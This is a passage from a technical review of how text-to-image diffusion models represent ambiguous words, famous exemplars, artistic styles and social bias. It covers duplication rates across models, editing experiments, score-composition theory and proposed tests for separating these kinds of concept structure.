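The dot product of $v$ is 0.9 with the animal vector and 0.78 with the sports vector, so both senses are present. The whole example lies in the plane, so deleting the projection leaves $(0, 0)$. In the real encoder, all the other dimensions would keep their values. The part of $v_2$ that lies along $v_1$ is $(0.6, 0)$, so $u = (0, 0.8)$. Stretching $u$ to length 1 gives

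$$\tilde v = (0,\,1)$$

Its dot product is now 0 with the animal vector and 0.8 with the sports vector. The edited vector then replaces the original in the prompt's encoding, and the denoiser generates the picture as usual.

White and Cotterell tried this on 14 prompts that had each produced duplication or alternation in earlier images. The table shows the results for seven of these prompts, with 30 images per version.

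| Prompt and its two senses | Unedited: sense 1 / sense 2 / both | Edited towards sense 1: only sense 1 | Edited towards sense 2: only sense 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bass (instrument, fish) | 16 / 14 / 0 | 29 | 27 |
| a bat (animal, sports equipment) | 30 / 0 / 0 | 30 | 16 |
| a crane (bird, machine) | 24 / 4 / 2 | 29 | 18 |
| a crane surrounded by nature (bird, machine) | 9 / 16 / 5 | 24 | 29 |
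| a seal (wax or official seal, animal) | 2 / 22 / 6 | 26 | 30 |
| a seal on an envelope (wax or official seal, animal) | 0 / 25 / 2 | 21 | 30 |
| a trunk (luggage, tree) | 15 / 13 / 2 | 30 | 28 |

Over all 14 prompts, 87% of the edited images showed only the intended sense. The edit even corrected "a seal on an envelope", for which the unedited model nearly always drew the animal. (Zawar and colleagues saw a similar failure in DiffusionPID, where a coworker in the prompt didn't stop the model from drawing "mole" as an animal.)

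#### What the editing proves

The edit works well, but its success doesn't show that the original vector was a sum of senses, because the procedure replaces the vector's original values in the plane. In the example, it would also return $(0, 1)$ if $v$ had been $(-0.5, -0.2)$, which points away from both senses. The experiment does show that these directions control which sense the model draws.

White and Cotterell argue that the encoding must include a sum of senses because they can rewrite it as a part inside the plane plus a remainder. But any vector can be split this way, using any plane.

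One of their own observations even counts against a simple sum. Vectors from ambiguous sentences tended to have negative dot products with both sense vectors. Suppose that $v = a v_1 + b v_2$ with positive weights $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\lVert v\rVert^2 = a\,(v\cdot v_1) + b\,(v\cdot v_2)$$

The left side is positive, so at least one of the dot products must be positive. The idea can be right only if something else in the encoding outweighs both senses, or if $v_1$ and $v_2$ represent something other than the senses. They may partly represent what words such as "vampire" and "cave" add to the encoding of "bat", and an ambiguous sentence would lack that addition.

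The frequencies don't fit an equal mixture either. The unedited prompts produced both senses in only 26 of 420 images (6.2%), although the researchers had chosen prompts with unstable meanings. The deliberate sums produced both things in 41.5% of images. Unequal weights could explain the difference, and "a bat" on its own gave the animal every time.

But one result supports the link between mixed encodings and duplication. The unedited prompt "a bat" never produced both senses in one image, while the version edited towards sports did in 8 of 30 images. The edit changed only the vector for "bat", and the other vectors probably still carried information about the animal. Conflicting information in an encoding can evidently put both senses in an image, even if the vector for an ambiguous word isn't literally a sum.

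A more direct test of the second premise would be to predict the ambiguous vector for "bat" from the average vectors for its two senses, using sentences that weren't used to compute those averages. If a weighted sum of the two averages predicted the vector much better than a weighted sum of an unrelated word's sense vectors, the encoding would contain something like a superposition. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* repeats the superposition explanation but doesn't test it.

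### Two meanings in one object

Chefer and colleagues used Conceptor to study three ambiguous prompts. For "big apple", Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the fruit and New York City as separate parts of the picture. For "crane" and "date", it generated a single object, but changing the coefficient of one word in the decomposition suggested that both senses had shaped it. Reducing the weight on "stork" changed the structure of the construction crane. They conclude that the crane's appearance came from the machine and its shape from the bird.

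A viewer might see only a construction crane, so this kind of fusion would be missing from a count of duplicated images. It is also harder to prove, because construction cranes already have long necks and almost any large change to the weighted sum can alter an object's structure. Lowering the weight of an unrelated but equally weighted word, such as the name of another animal, would show whether "stork" has a special effect on the shape.

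For the word "date", DALL-E 2 put a couple and a fruit in the same scene, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew one object. So whether two senses appear side by side or fuse doesn't depend only on the word.

### 171 homonyms in eleven models

*Un-Doubling Diffusion* measured how often duplication happens when the prompt is a single word. The team used two language models to list 330 homonyms, and linguists reduced the list to 171 whose senses are distinct and easy to draw. They excluded words such as "orange", whose senses overlap because the fruit is that colour. The team then generated 50 images per word with each of 11 open models, or 94,050 images in total.

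Crowdworkers saw each image with a list of the word's senses and marked every one they recognised. At least three people labelled each image, and the team added more, up to nine, when the labellers disagreed. About one image in eleven still did not reach the required agreement. Among the rest, about 95% showed no duplication.

| Model | No listed sense | One sense | Two or more senses |
|---|---|---|---|
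| Playground 2.5 | 9.1% | 83.9% | 7.0% |
| Kandinsky 3 | 11.9% | 82.0% | 6.1% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 9.9% | 84.1% | 6.0% |
| PixArt Alpha | 29.7% | 64.8% | 5.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.4% | 87.6% | 5.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 10.6% | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 12.3% | 83.0% | 4.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 13.7% | 81.8% | 4.5% |
| PixArt Sigma | 25.6% | 70.3% | 4.1% |
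| SDXL | 28.5% | 68.1% | 3.4% |
| CogView 4 | 25.3% | 71.8% | 2.9% |

A model that often draws something unrelated to the word has fewer chances to show more than one of the word's senses in an image. Among images that show at least one listed sense, PixArt Alpha's rate rises to 7.8%, slightly above Playground's 7.7%, and CogView 4's is still the lowest at 3.9%.

Across the 11 models, the team found no correlation between duplication and the size of either the image model or its text encoder. This result doesn't support White and Cotterell's earlier suggestion that larger models duplicate more because they have enough capacity to keep unlikely senses, although a comparison of DALL-E 2 with smaller competing models had seemed to support it.

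The rate also varied widely around the average from word to word. Nearly forty words never produced two senses. The rate was 2.5% for "crane" and 6.9% for "date", but 42.2% for "capital", 57.4% for "diamond" and 59.5% for "heel".

Some of the high rates may have little to do with ambiguity. A foot in a high-heeled shoe shows two kinds of heel, and a cut diamond can be diamond-shaped. "Capital" can mean a city or the top of a column, and pictures of capital cities often show government buildings with columns. These images count as duplicates even though they may contain no mistakes.

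### Why 80% and 5% don't measure progress

DALL-E 2 duplicated homonyms in about 80% of images in 2022, and the 11 later models did so in about 5%. The two experiments tested different things, so the drop doesn't show that the problem has almost disappeared. Rassin and colleagues mostly chose contexts that suited both senses, to show that duplication could happen. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* used words without context, for which a model can draw its default sense.

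How often both senses appear depends heavily on the prompt. In 2022, DALL-E 2 drew both senses of "crane" in all 12 images for a prompt describing a crane carrying a heavy material with fish in the background. That same year, White and Cotterell found both in only 2 of 30 Stable Diffusion images for the plain prompt "a crane". Their overall rate for short prompts was 6.2%, close to the later average of 5%.

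The single word "date" is the only prompt used in both the DALL-E 2 experiment and the later one. Two of its meanings appeared together in 7 of 12 images from DALL-E 2 and in 6.9% of images from the later experiment's 11 models. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 12 DALL-E 2 images, but one word is weak evidence about homonyms in general. In the later experiment, 44.4% of the images for "date" also showed none of the word's listed senses.

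To measure progress, researchers could run all 17 original prompts on current models, with enough seeds, and give the people counting the same instructions as before. Running matching prompts that specify the word's sense would show how many of the second objects come from the context alone.

### Words captured by proper names

When a word is also a name, a model can draw the named character or person more often than the word's ordinary meanings. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* found that "stitch" produced the cartoon character Stitch in 63.6% of images and a sewing stitch in 18.0%. For "bill", 69.1% of the images showed a person, apparently someone named Bill, while 23.3% showed a banknote and 2.5% a payment bill.

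"Bat" produced the animal in 87.3% of images and Batman in 38.5%, although "Batman" is a different word. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a quarter of the images must have shown both. None of the images showed a baseball bat.

These cases resemble exemplars in that a general word leads to a particular character or person. But Obama is an example of a president, while the name "Stitch" is a separate meaning that shares only its spelling with the ordinary word. Batman falls somewhere in between, because his costume is modelled on the animal.

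The lack of capital letters may contribute. If the text encoder ignores capitalisation, as CLIP's tokenizer does, "stitch" and "Stitch" are the same input. Captions about a popular film character could then easily outnumber captions about sewing.

### Expanding the prompt

A longer prompt can make clear which sense of a word the user means. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* measured this effect by having a language model expand each of the 171 words into one or two sentences, then generating new images with PixArt Alpha. "Bass", for example, was expanded into a description of a fish leaping out of a lake at sunrise.

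According to the crowdworkers, duplication fell only from 5.54% to 5.03%. With at most 8,550 images in each group, a difference this small could be due to chance. The expanded prompts more clearly reduced the share of images that showed no listed sense, from 29.7% to 10.7%. Among images that showed at least one sense, duplication therefore fell from about 7.8% to 5.6%.

The improvement was much larger, from 9.58% to 5.66%, when measured with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as an automatic judge. The crowdworkers' figures are more credible, because the judge's answers matched theirs on about 92% of images, while always answering "no duplication" would have matched on about 95%.

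Automatic prompt expansion can introduce a second sense as well as remove one. A sentence about a mountain spring surrounded by blossom, for example, would describe both a source of water and a season. With the longer prompts, no images for "capital" showed both senses, but 80% of those for "spring" and 84% of those for "cape" did. Across all 11 models, the rates for the bare words were 16.2% for "spring" and 20.5% for "cape", though the paper doesn't list PixArt Alpha's own rates for them.

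Translation also creates ambiguity. The Russian word "свидание" refers only to a romantic or social meeting, but its English translation, "date", can also mean a fruit or a day. The team used Playground 2.5 to generate images from the English translations of 37 Russian words, which correspond to 17 English homonyms. In 50% of the images, the model drew a sense that the Russian word doesn't have. When a language model expanded the Russian word before translation, that share fell to 22%, and duplication fell from 16.5% to 8.9%.

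The Russian words for a fingernail and a metal nail are both translated as "nail", and the model drew a fingernail every time, so it was wrong in every image meant to show a metal nail. Any model that always draws the same sense will have a 50% error rate on such a pair. The drop to 22% is more informative, because it shows that the added context often survived translation and affected the picture.

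### Language-model encoders

The 11-model comparison offers little evidence that newer text encoders reduce duplication. SDXL, which uses only CLIP encoders, had a rate of 3.4%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which adds the language model T5-XXL, had 5.0%. Among images with at least one listed sense, the rates were closer, at 4.8% and 5.4%. But the prompts were bare words, so the comparison doesn't test the main advantage of a strong language model, which is that it can tell from context which crane a sentence is about. There seems to be no similar count for the newest systems, such as FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image-2.0.

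*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) examines the inside of a recent model rather than counting pictures. The model is a fast version of FLUX.1 that uses T5 as an encoder. The researchers trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, to trace how one feature contributes to another. They then tested proposed paths by strengthening or weakening the features along them during generation.

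Traces by Mazur and colleagues confirm that the computation depends more on the prompt in the early steps and more on the emerging image later. If the choice between two senses follows this pattern, the model makes it early. Tracing the bird and machine features for "a crane" across steps would test this and show whether both are active at first.

Much of the interpretation of a prompt may happen in the image model itself. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, removed the context from the text encodings of three diffusion transformers, including FLUX.2 Klein, whose encoder is the language model Qwen3, by replacing each word's vector with the average of its vectors in unrelated sentences. The best version averaged only over sentences where the word had the same position as in the prompt. A vision-language model rated the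 resulting images about as good as those from the normal encodings, even for prompts involving counting, colours or spatial relations.

For "crane", such an average would combine vectors from sentences about birds with vectors from sentences about machines, so it would literally be a superposition. If the model still drew a machine for "a crane lifting a steel beam", the denoiser would have to be inferring the meaning from the neighbouring words. Homonym prompts would therefore be a good test of this method. The existing results show that these models can often work without context from the encoder, but not that they make no use of it when it is available.

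Leakage and fusion between different words also persist. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Sana, a diffusion transformer with a language-model encoder. For "a blue banana and a green vase", Sana drew a yellow banana and a blue vase. For three refrigerators and two rabbits, it drew four rabbits and merged some of them with the refrigerators. The blue moved to the wrong object, whereas the gold in the golden fish example coloured both objects. Neither of Sana's errors involves a homonym, since the merged rabbits and refrigerators come from two separate words.

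A sentence can be ambiguous even when its words aren't. In Yamaki and colleagues' example, "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child could have the telescope, and Sana drew it with the boy. Their method takes the intended reading as an extra input, rewrites the prompt to allow only that reading, and guides the telescope towards the right child during generation. On a benchmark of such sentences, it did significantly better than the methods they compared it with, including one that kept the ambiguous sentence in the prompt and added a description of the intended scene.

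## How to tell the four kinds apart

When a picture of "a rapper" resembles Tupac, the model may be relying on famous examples, associating rappers with Black men, or both, since Tupac was a Black man. Before testing which kind of structure a concept has, a researcher needs to know which of the four kinds can occur together.

### Are the four kinds rivals?

Exemplars, artistic styles and word senses are kinds of parts a concept can have. Obama's face can be a part of "a president", Monet's brushwork a part of "a painter" and the bird a part of "a crane". Bias can be understood instead as a relation between how often a group or trait appears and a yardstick, such as equal shares or shares of the real workforce. On this reading, a concept can show both a bias and one of the other structures.

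A model's reliance on exemplars and its gender bias can each change while the other stays the same, so they can't be competing answers to one question. For example, two imaginary models both draw men in 95 of 100 pictures of "a rapper", but one mixes the faces of a few stars while the other invents a new face every time. Their bias, measured against equal shares, is identical, although only the first relies on exemplars. If that model had learned as many famous women as men, it might draw women in half of the pictures. It would then have no gender bias but would still rely on exemplars.

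The argument against treating bias as only a relation is that it leaves some words in Conceptor's lists without a category. "Overweight" in the list for "opera singer" and "nerdy" in the list for "a professor" are not people, styles or second meanings. Measuring a part against a standard, such as equal shares, also doesn't distinguish bias from the other kinds, because every kind of part can be measured that way. A model that draws the animal for nearly every "bat" is as far from equal shares as one that draws a man for nearly every doctor.

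The objection about the lists is correct, and the simplest answer is to count social traits as another kind of part. Whether such a part is a bias still depends on the yardstick. If a model drew overweight opera singers as often as they occur in real opera houses, the trait would be part of the concept but not a bias relative to the real-world share. The point about yardsticks is also true, but people reserve the word "bias" for social groups because a shortage of women matters more than a shortage of baseball bats.

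The relational reading therefore still holds, with one more kind of part added. This means we can't tell whether a concept is biased by experimenting on its parts, or find out what it is made of by counting men and women.

### Five tests and their predictions

The table shows the expected result of each test for a concept with only one kind of structure. Mixed concepts will match more than one column.

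| Test | Exemplars | Artistic style | Word senses | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the parts over many seeds | The same few people recur | One manner recurs, whatever the subject | Unrelated things take turns, share a picture or fuse | A group's share differs from the yardstick |
| 2. Remove one part and keep the seed | The face shifts towards the remaining people | The surface changes and the subject stays | One sense disappears, or a fused object changes shape or material | The group's share changes over many images |
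| 3. Add context that fixes the meaning | The people stay | The style stays | The other sense disappears | The skew stays |
| 4. Swap a name for a description of the same traits | The likeness weakens | The artist's particular manner weakens | No change, unless the name is itself one of the senses | No information, if the description states the group |
| 5. Compare with the training captions | A few people appear in many pictures captioned with the word | Pictures captioned with the word share a style | The word accompanies unrelated sets of pictures | Shows whether the model copied or changed the skew |

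Counting and adding context require only finished images and the final prompt. Removing or swapping a part that the prompt doesn't name requires access to the model's internals, and the last test requires its training data. No published study seems to have run all five tests on one concept, so most of these predictions are untested.

### Counting parts over many seeds

Suppose a researcher generates 100 images of "a crane" from 100 seeds and records whether each shows a bird, a machine or both. Here are three possible results, all invented:

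| Only a bird | Only a machine | Both | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | Alternation |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | Often side by side |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | One sense, or fusion |

If 50 images show a bird, 50 show a machine and none shows both, the model evidently draws one sense per picture. The true rate of pictures with both could still be as high as about 3%, because 100 images are too few to rule out rare events. If 40 images show both, the model can draw the two senses together but doesn't always.

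When all 100 images show a machine, a researcher can't tell by counting whether the model uses only the machine sense or blends it with the bird sense. The researcher has to remove each part of the concept in turn. Suppose removing the machine changes the object's material in 90 images, and removing the bird changes its outline in 85, while removing an unrelated part of equal weight changes the outline in only 10. Both senses then shape the object.

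White and Cotterell provide real counts for images made from deliberate averages of two encoded prompts and for images made from a single ambiguous word. The last column shows how many of the 30 images would contain both things if each appeared independently. For example, 19 images for "dog" and "lake" contained a dog and 27 contained a lake, so the expected number with both is 19 × 27 / 30, or about 17.

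| Input | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "lake" averaged | 3 | 11 | 16 | 17.1 |
| "cat" and "tree" averaged | 6 | 2 | 22 | 22.4 |
| "goat" and "crown" averaged | 11 | 4 | 11 | 11.0 |
| "bear" and "waterfall" averaged | 10 | 12 | 6 | 9.6 |
| "a trunk" (luggage, tree) | 15 | 13 | 2 | 8.5 |
| "a bass" (instrument, fish) | 16 | 14 | 0 | 7.5 |

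In most of the averaged pairs, the two things appear together about as often as they would if they were independent. The two senses of "trunk" appear together much less often than that, as do the two senses of "bass", so the model seems to select one sense. This is another reason to doubt that an ambiguous word works like a simple sum of its senses. However, the averaged pairs were also easier to combine in one scene.

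A count also needs a baseline, because a prompt for one part may produce the other as well. White and Cotterell discarded the pair "a dog in a public square" and "a tree in a public square" because the dog prompt often produced trees by itself. The researcher must decide in advance what counts as present. When White and Cotterell averaged "a wall painted red" and "a wall painted blue", they usually got a wall in one colour and something else, such as a door, in the other.

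### Why the same parts can alternate or fuse

Alternation and fusion can occur with gender as well as with word senses. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) produced both in Stable Diffusion. Their method edits the score, the direction of change that would make a noisy image more probable. The denoiser's noise estimate provides the same information on a different scale.

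They began with the prompt "a portrait of a mathematician", which almost always produced men. When they replaced the part of the score that controls sex with the corresponding part for "person", they got men in some images and women in others. When they used the average of the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", the figures looked androgynous. They illustrate both results with sample images.

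The difference follows from how the scores combine. If half of the pictures for a prompt should show men and half women, the correct score for a noisy image $x$ is

$$s(x) = w(x)\,s_m(x) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\,s_f(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_m(x)}{p_m(x) + p_f(x)}$$

Here $s_m$ and $s_f$ are the scores for male and female pictures, and $w(x)$ is the probability that the noisy image will become a picture of a man. Once the face begins to look male, $w$ approaches 1 and the female score stops mattering. Each image therefore ends up as one gender, which varies with the seed. With both weights fixed at one half, the image never settles on either gender.

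In a simplified one-dimensional example, male faces cluster around $-3$ and female faces around $3$, each with a variance of 1. The scores of the two clusters are $-(x+3)$ and $-(x-3)$, and their average with fixed, equal weights is $-x$. That is the score of a single cluster around 0, halfway between the two groups, where hardly any real faces lie.

The same reasoning applies to two presidents, two styles, or a bird and a machine. The way the parts are arranged therefore doesn't show what they are, and a fused object doesn't prove that a word is ambiguous.

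### Removing a part

Removing a part is easy to interpret only if the remaining parts keep contributing what they did before. This is the case when parts add up, and Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, worked out conditions under which they do. They study a common way to combine prompts, which starts from the score of some background distribution $p_b$ and adds what each concept changes:

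$$\nabla \log \hat p(x) = \nabla \log p_b(x) + \sum_i \big(\nabla \log p_i(x) - \nabla \log p_b(x)\big)$$

This corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

$$\hat p(x) \propto p_b(x) \prod_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}$$

They prove that the result combines the concepts correctly if the features vary independently in the background and each concept changes only its own set of features, leaving the others as they are in the background. The features can be abstract, such as style and content.

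Take an invented collection in which one picture in ten shows a dog and, independently, one in ten is an oil painting. Oil paintings of dogs then make up 0.01 of the collection, 0.1 of the dog pictures and 0.1 of the oil paintings. The formula gives them

$$0.01 \times \frac{0.1}{0.01} \times \frac{0.1}{0.01} = 1$$

and everything else gets zero, so every picture is an oil painting of a dog. Now combine "dog" with "horse" in a collection where each picture shows a single animal. Every picture has a probability of zero under one of the two prompts, so nothing is left. A real network will still produce an image, but the theory gives no reason to expect a sensible one.

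Bradley and colleagues saw this contrast in SDXL. "Photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat", but combining it with "photo of a horse" gave an unexpected result. They show only one picture of each combination, but they note that in earlier research, combinations of style and content worked consistently, while "a bird" and "a flower" failed to combine.

If this carries over to the parts of a single word, styles should be the easiest to remove cleanly, because they mostly affect different features from the subject. Two presidents, however, both affect the same face, and a bird and a machine may both affect the same object. Removing one can change what the other contributes, so the size of the resulting change wouldn't measure the removed part's contribution.

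The choice of background matters too. In simple computer-generated scenes, Bradley and colleagues combined distributions that each had one object in a fixed place. With an empty scene as the background, they could add several objects before the quality declined. When the background was a scene with one object in a random place, many combinations contained no objects. A researcher who subtracts the score for "Trump" from the score for "a president" also has to choose a background, and "a man" might give a different answer from an empty prompt.

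#### Attributes that change together

Wang and colleagues try to isolate a concept more precisely. To change the style of a picture, they compare the scores for several styles of the same subject and find the directions in which they differ. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the edited score is

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I - P)\,s_{\text{original}} + P\,s_{\text{new}}$$

The edit replaces the style part and leaves the rest alone. Ten raters compared it with two other methods on 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting, and judged which method best kept the subject while producing the style. They preferred the edit in 47.6% of cases, simply adding the score for the style in 16.4%, and an ordinary prompt in 16.2%. They considered all three bad in the remaining 19.8%. Isolating the style evidently works better than adding it,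 though far from always.

The method requires that the visible features of one concept not depend on the value of the other. Wang and colleagues give sex and species as a counterexample. Male deer have antlers and male humans don't, so no single set of features represents "male" for both. Wang and colleagues tested their edit on this case, and it failed. The visible features of gender may also depend on age or profession. If removing the "male" part from "a doctor" also makes the figure younger, the change in age doesn't prove that the concept has a separate part for age.

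#### How and where the parts enter

The result of mixing two concepts also depends on how they enter the network. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Olearo, Longari and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: averaging the two encoded prompts, changing from one prompt to the other partway through generation, alternating between them from step to step, and giving one prompt to the earlier layers of the denoiser and the other to the later layers.

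The prompt that controlled the early steps or layers tended to determine the overall shape, while the other supplied the details. With "peacock" and "eagle", one order could produce a peacock with an eagle's beak, and the reverse order an eagle with a peacock's plumage. Chefer and colleagues' crane is similarly divided, with the shape of a bird and the appearance of a machine. This might be because the two senses matter at different stages, which removing a word for the whole process would not reveal.

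A hundred participants ranked the blends for 22 pairs of prompts. No method beat averaging for pairs from the same class, such as a lion and a cat. But for a portrait and a famous painting, participants preferred switching back and forth over averaging in 82% of comparisons. The researchers picked the most appealing of ten seeds for each method, so the rankings compare the methods' best results and don't measure how often each method succeeds.

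Olearo and colleagues also found that images from one seed share poses, colours and layouts even when the prompts differ. This can distort the results of a removal test, since the images from before and after the removal may look alike because they started from the same noise, not because the concept remains. The researcher should measure how similar the original is to an image made from the same seed with an unrelated prompt, and use that similarity as the baseline for judging the removal.

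A visible feature may remain even after the word that seems to explain it is deleted from the prompt. Zawar and colleagues generated a giraffe with a cow-like face from a prompt that mentioned both animals, and deleting "cow" hardly changed the picture. Either "giraffe" and the starting noise were enough to produce that face, or the face changed too little to notice. In another picture, which mixed a hair dryer with a toothbrush, their map of what only "toothbrush" contributed highlighted the bristles. Comparing such regions separately would be more sensitive than using a single similarity score for the whole image.

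### Context, descriptions and captions

Adding context to a prompt separates word senses from exemplars. The prompt "a crane lifting a steel beam" should produce no birds if the model uses the context correctly, but "a president giving a speech" should still produce Obama's features. "The president of a small software company" is a harder test because it changes which meaning of "president" applies. If the faces still resemble Obama and Trump, the model connects those men with the word itself; otherwise, it connects them only with the sense "head of state".

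This test assumes that the model uses the context and that the context contributes nothing else. Both assumptions can fail, as in the earlier examples of "mole" and the baseball stadium. Testing the same sense in several unrelated contexts makes either error easier to spot.

Replacing a name with a description tests whether a picture depends on that particular individual. In one picture of a frog, Chefer and colleagues found that the overall appearance came from "toad" and the colour from "Kermit". If "green" at the same weight produced the same image, the result would not depend on the puppet. A description replacing a president's name would have to cover age, build, hair, skin colour and clothes.

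A description that is too vague makes the name seem more important than it is, because it leaves out traits that have nothing to do with identity. One that is too detailed can reproduce the person's likeness without the name, as happened with the celebrities discussed earlier. The researcher can check for both problems by generating images from the description alone and comparing the faces with the real person's.

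Training captions can show where a part of a concept came from, although a match is only a correlation. The source was known in an example from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on a few photographs of a toy with a carpet background. When they asked for the toy in front of the Eiffel Tower, the images tended to include carpet. Counting would have identified the carpet as a recurring part of the concept, but only the training pictures could explain why it was there.

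If the captions are public, the researcher should select those that resemble the prompt, as Seshadri and colleagues did. Images whose captions lack the word may also matter, and later training with rewards can change what the model draws even though the captions stay the same.

### Four mixed cases

All seven people whom Chefer and colleagues list as exemplars for "rapper" are men, and most are Black. Suppose (these figures are also invented) a model draws men in 96 of 100 pictures of rappers, and 60 faces match one of the seven better than they match similar-looking strangers. The researcher then replaces the names with words describing Black men in hooded jackets. If the matches fall to 8, the named individuals were influencing the faces. The number of men will stay high either way because the description specifies men, so this swap can't show where the gender skew comes from.

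The researcher could find that source by removing the names without adding a description. If the number of men drops from 96 to 55, the names caused most of the skew. If it stays at 96, the other parts are enough to maintain the skew. In both cases the original pictures were biased relative to equal shares, and "rapper" would belong in two columns of the table.

In the concept "painter", "Monet" could contribute the artist's likeness or his style. Olearo and colleagues found that an artist's name can contribute both. They blended "a portrait of a man" with "Starry Night by van Gogh", and several of their methods made the man resemble Van Gogh's self-portraits. *The Starry Night* is a landscape without people, so the face must have come from the artist's name or from other associations with the painting. They saw no such effect with paintings by Monet, Munch, Vermeer or Picasso, and suggest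 that the training data contained many of Van Gogh's self-portraits.

This makes it more likely that "Monet" contributes a style, but the comparison used one seed and the researchers judged the faces by eye. For "a painter", the person at the easel and the canvas need separate measurements. Replacing "Monet" with "old man with a long white beard" should preserve the figure if the name supplied the man. Replacing it with words for loose brushwork and pale colours should preserve the canvas if the name supplied the style. If the first substitute preserves only the figure and the second preserves only the canvas, Monet is both an exemplar and a style.

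The exemplars for "president" are all American, which might count as a bias, a word sense or a side effect of fame. The list is heavily skewed relative to the world's presidents, but it may be much less skewed relative to English captions, where "the president" often means the American one. Conceptor's restriction to single tokens may add to the skew.

A researcher could replace the seven names with those of presidents from other countries, keeping the total weight the same, and refit the coefficients. If the new list rebuilt the pictures equally well, the original names would mostly have supplied a man in a suit. If the pictures got worse, the researcher would still need to check whether the faces or the American flags had changed. The prompt "the president of France" would then show whether the American features appear only when no country is named or persist even when the prompt rules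 them out.

Batman appeared in many of the "bat" images in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, although he is neither a kind of bat nor a dictionary meaning of the word. A model learns meanings from captions, so he could become another sense of "bat" for the model if many of his pictures have "bat" as a separate word in their captions, or if the tokenizer splits his name into "bat" and "man".

Changing the prompt should help settle which kind Batman is. If "a bat hanging from the roof of a cave" eliminates Batman as reliably as it eliminates the baseball bat, he behaves like a word sense. If the animal still has a cape or a masked human face, the model is fusing the two, and counting separate figures would underestimate how often this happens. If Batman appears even for "a small flying mammal", the model must connect him with the animal itself, not only with the word "bat".
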